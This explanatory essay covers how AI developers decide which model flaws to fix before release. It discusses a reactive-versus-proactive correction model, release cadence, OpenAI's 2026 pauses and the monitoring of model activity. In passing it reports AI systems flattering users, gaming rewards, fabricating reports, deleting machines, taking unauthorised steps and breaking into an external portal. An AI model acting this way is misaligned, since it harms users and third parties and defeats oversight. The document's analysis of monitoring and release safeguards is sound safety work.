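The same reasoning applies to harms well short of extinction. A chatbot's next version can't help someone who killed himself after months of conversations with it. At least one person dies before anyone can learn from such a flaw in use, and usually more do. In the worked example of a staged release, a model available to only 1% of users still caused about 1,030 cases before the fix when the developer relied on users' reports.

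### Patching one failure or a whole group

When developers see a failure, they can also try to correct the model in all the situations that share its cause. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from NVIDIA, calls this proactive correction, in contrast to reactive correction, which repairs only the reported failure.

Chang and colleagues start from a fatal crash in 2023, when a car using automated driving software hit a parked fire engine. They found no later reports of such crashes, so they suppose that the maker fixed that particular scenario. In 2025 a car from the same maker failed near a parked school bus. They argue that this second failure would not have happened if the maker had trained its cars to stop for any public service vehicle parked in traffic with people nearby. The example is a little weaker than they make it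 sound. According to the titles of the reports they cite, the 2023 car was on Tesla's Autopilot, while the 2025 car was on FSD, a different product, and knocked down child-sized dummies.

Their mathematical model is more useful. Suppose a model fails in M distinct scenarios, and in each round of use one scenario comes up at random. If the model still fails in it, the developer attempts a repair, which succeeds with probability p_R. When s scenarios remain unfixed, the chance of meeting one and repairing it in a given round is p_R × s/M, so the next repair takes M/(p_R × s) rounds on average. Adding these up from s = M down to s = 1 gives the expected number of rounds needed to repair everything:

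T_R = (M/p_R) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

Now suppose the scenarios fall into K equal groups, each with a shared cause, and the developer tries to repair a whole group at a time, with success probability p_P. The same reasoning gives

T_P = (K/p_P) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

With 1,000 scenarios and a 50% success rate per repair, reactive correction takes about 15,000 rounds. The last 10 scenarios account for nearly 40% of those rounds, because by then the developer is mostly waiting for one of the remaining failures to appear. If the scenarios fall into 100 groups of 10, and group repairs work only 25% of the time, proactive correction takes about 2,100 rounds. It would still take fewer rounds than reactive correction if group repairs succeeded only a fourteenth as often as single ones.

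Proactive correction loses its advantage if the failures have nothing in common. With 1,000 groups of one scenario each, and the same success rates, it takes twice as long as reactive correction. Chang and colleagues write that even then the backlog of known but unrepaired failures is no worse, but under their formula it is larger whenever group repairs succeed less often, which they assume throughout. They accept that reactive correction may be enough when there are few possible errors, when failures share no causes, or when a general repair is vastly harder. An urgent fault also needs a quick patch, whatever repair follows.

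The paper includes no experiment, and in its model every scenario is equally likely, which is far from true of chatbot conversations. Proactive correction reduces how much exposure a developer needs, but even a proactive developer has to wait for the first failure in each group.

Grouping is also harder for chatbots than for cars. Chang and colleagues suggest listing conditions from documents such as driving handbooks, but there is no handbook for conversation. Failures that belong in the same group may also look unrelated, since the kind of faulty reward that produced the goblins could also produce overconfident reports. A developer that grouped failures by cause would check the other reward signals after finding the faulty one. OpenAI did something like this with its long-running model. It wrote tests from the incidents, which is reactive, but it also trained the model to remember instructions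 during long runs, which should help with failures nobody had yet seen.

### Whether lessons arrive in time

Developers can apply a lesson from one model to a later one only if they learn it before the later model's training has gone too far, and competition leaves them little time. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but as of June 2026 no later model had led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

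Seven weeks is the time between successive leading models across all companies, so any one company's release interval may differ. OpenAI's is close, averaging 52 days. Epoch's table lists its releases as GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026.

Let G be the time between releases and L the time a developer takes to notice a flaw, trace it and clean up the training process. Over a period T, the number of complete rounds of learning from one model to a later one is at most about

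T / max(G, L)

If G is 7 weeks and L is 16 weeks, a developer makes seven releases a year but completes only about three rounds of learning. The goblins fit this pattern. In the roughly four months between first counting them and finding the cause, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 was already in training with the fault. OpenAI would have learned faster by tracing the cause sooner, but not by releasing models more often.

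If G is longer than L, the developer can use the spare time to repair faults in the current model through updates and watch for slower effects. Many repairs don't require a new model. Anthropic, for example, could repair its servers and Claude Code without training anything.

Effects on users are the hardest flaws to correct when models are replaced quickly. Someone who used ChatGPT daily from August 2025 to the following April may have talked to five or six different models. If she was lonelier by the end, researchers would have trouble identifying which model was responsible, even with a well-designed study, and the developer would already have withdrawn or replaced most of them.

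Competition also weakens the case for holding a model back. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. If a developer delays a model with a dangerous ability for longer than that, similar abilities may by then be available in a model nobody can recall. This is a serious objection to long unilateral delays over dangerous capabilities. It is a much weaker objection to delays over behavioural flaws, because a rival's model has its own faults and its release doesn't force anyone to ship a model that fabricates its reports.

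### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence that developers can slow down despite competition, at least for a few weeks, although they sometimes suggest otherwise.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. For cyberattacks, the Critical level includes the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause internal activities that fell short of stricter security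 requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. After the July incident at Hugging Face, the company had stopped its frontier models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research clusters, then decided which workloads could resume one at a time. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

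The new monitoring continues to cost money after the pause. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it writes each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff who receive an alert about a critical security boundary are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

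During the two-week pause, the company's engineers rebuilt isolated environments, tested them against attack and extended monitoring to training runs that had none. This work took time and people but did not depend on rare flaws appearing, so it was more useful than another two weeks of the same tests would have been.

The August pauses don't show that a leading developer would hold back its best model for six months while rivals went ahead, and none has yet done so. The first pause came after an attack had already harmed another company. Two weeks is less than a third of the median time a model spends in the lead, and Astra still came out in September. GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation is a stronger example, because OpenAI gave up a finished product over its behaviour, but it had GPT-6.2 Astra ready seven weeks later.

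The pauses also show that correcting a flaw before release can be too late. OpenAI never meant to release the model that broke into the Australian portal. Delaying a launch protects users, but it does not prevent harm from a model that can already reach the internet from the laboratory.

### Deciding flaw by flaw

Whether to fix a flaw before release depends on how often it occurs, whether the harm can be undone, and whether the developer can simulate the exposure that reveals it. Reversibility matters most. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would occur about 30 times in three days. The developer can repair the failure after release if it only garbles a table, but should repair it before release if it persuades people to stop taking essential medicine, because that harm could be permanent.

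The answer to Brundage's question about the burden of proof therefore depends on how easy the harm is to undo. If it is easy, people who want to delay release should have to justify the delay. Otherwise, the developer should have to show that the model is safe enough to release.

In the table, "common" means more than 1 in 1,000 responses or tasks, and "rare" means too infrequent for replay to detect, below about 1 in 200,000. OpenAI hasn't published absolute rates for flattery or goblins, so their positions in the table are guesses.

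| How often it occurs | Can the harm be undone? | Can the developer simulate the exposure? | What to do | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Mostly | Yes | Write the missing test and fix the flaw before release | GPT-4o's flattery, Bing's long conversations |
| Between common and rare | Yes | Yes | Replay past conversations, and release with the flaw only if it is trivial | Calculator hacking, goblins |
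| Rare | Yes | No | Release in stages, with a good grader and an old version ready | A harmless fault once in 10 million conversations |
| Varies by server | Yes | Only on the live servers | Test quality there continuously and roll back | Anthropic's compiler bug |
| Common in agents' tasks | Often not | Partly | Block the action or make the agent ask, and hold the release if that fails | GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions, GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorised steps |
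| Small effects on many users, or severe ones on a few | Slowly, if at all | No | Run a trial for as long as the harm takes to develop, then follow users after release | Loneliness, emotional reliance |
| Rare or unknown | No | No | Cut off the access that makes the harm possible, during training as well | The Australian portal |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though its own simulation had forecast a rise in seriously unwanted actions. Under the table's criteria, a rate of about 1 in 400 internal coding tasks, with some of the damage permanent, would have required blocking each deletion or asking permission first.

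A developer can also make a flaw less urgent to fix without finding its cause. If a cloud service keeps deleted machines for 30 days, an agent that deletes the wrong one causes a temporary disruption instead of a permanent loss. If an agent works on a copy of a database and a person approves the final changes, fixes for most of its mistakes can wait for the next version. These safeguards slow the work somewhat, and they only limit harm to things that someone can copy or restore.
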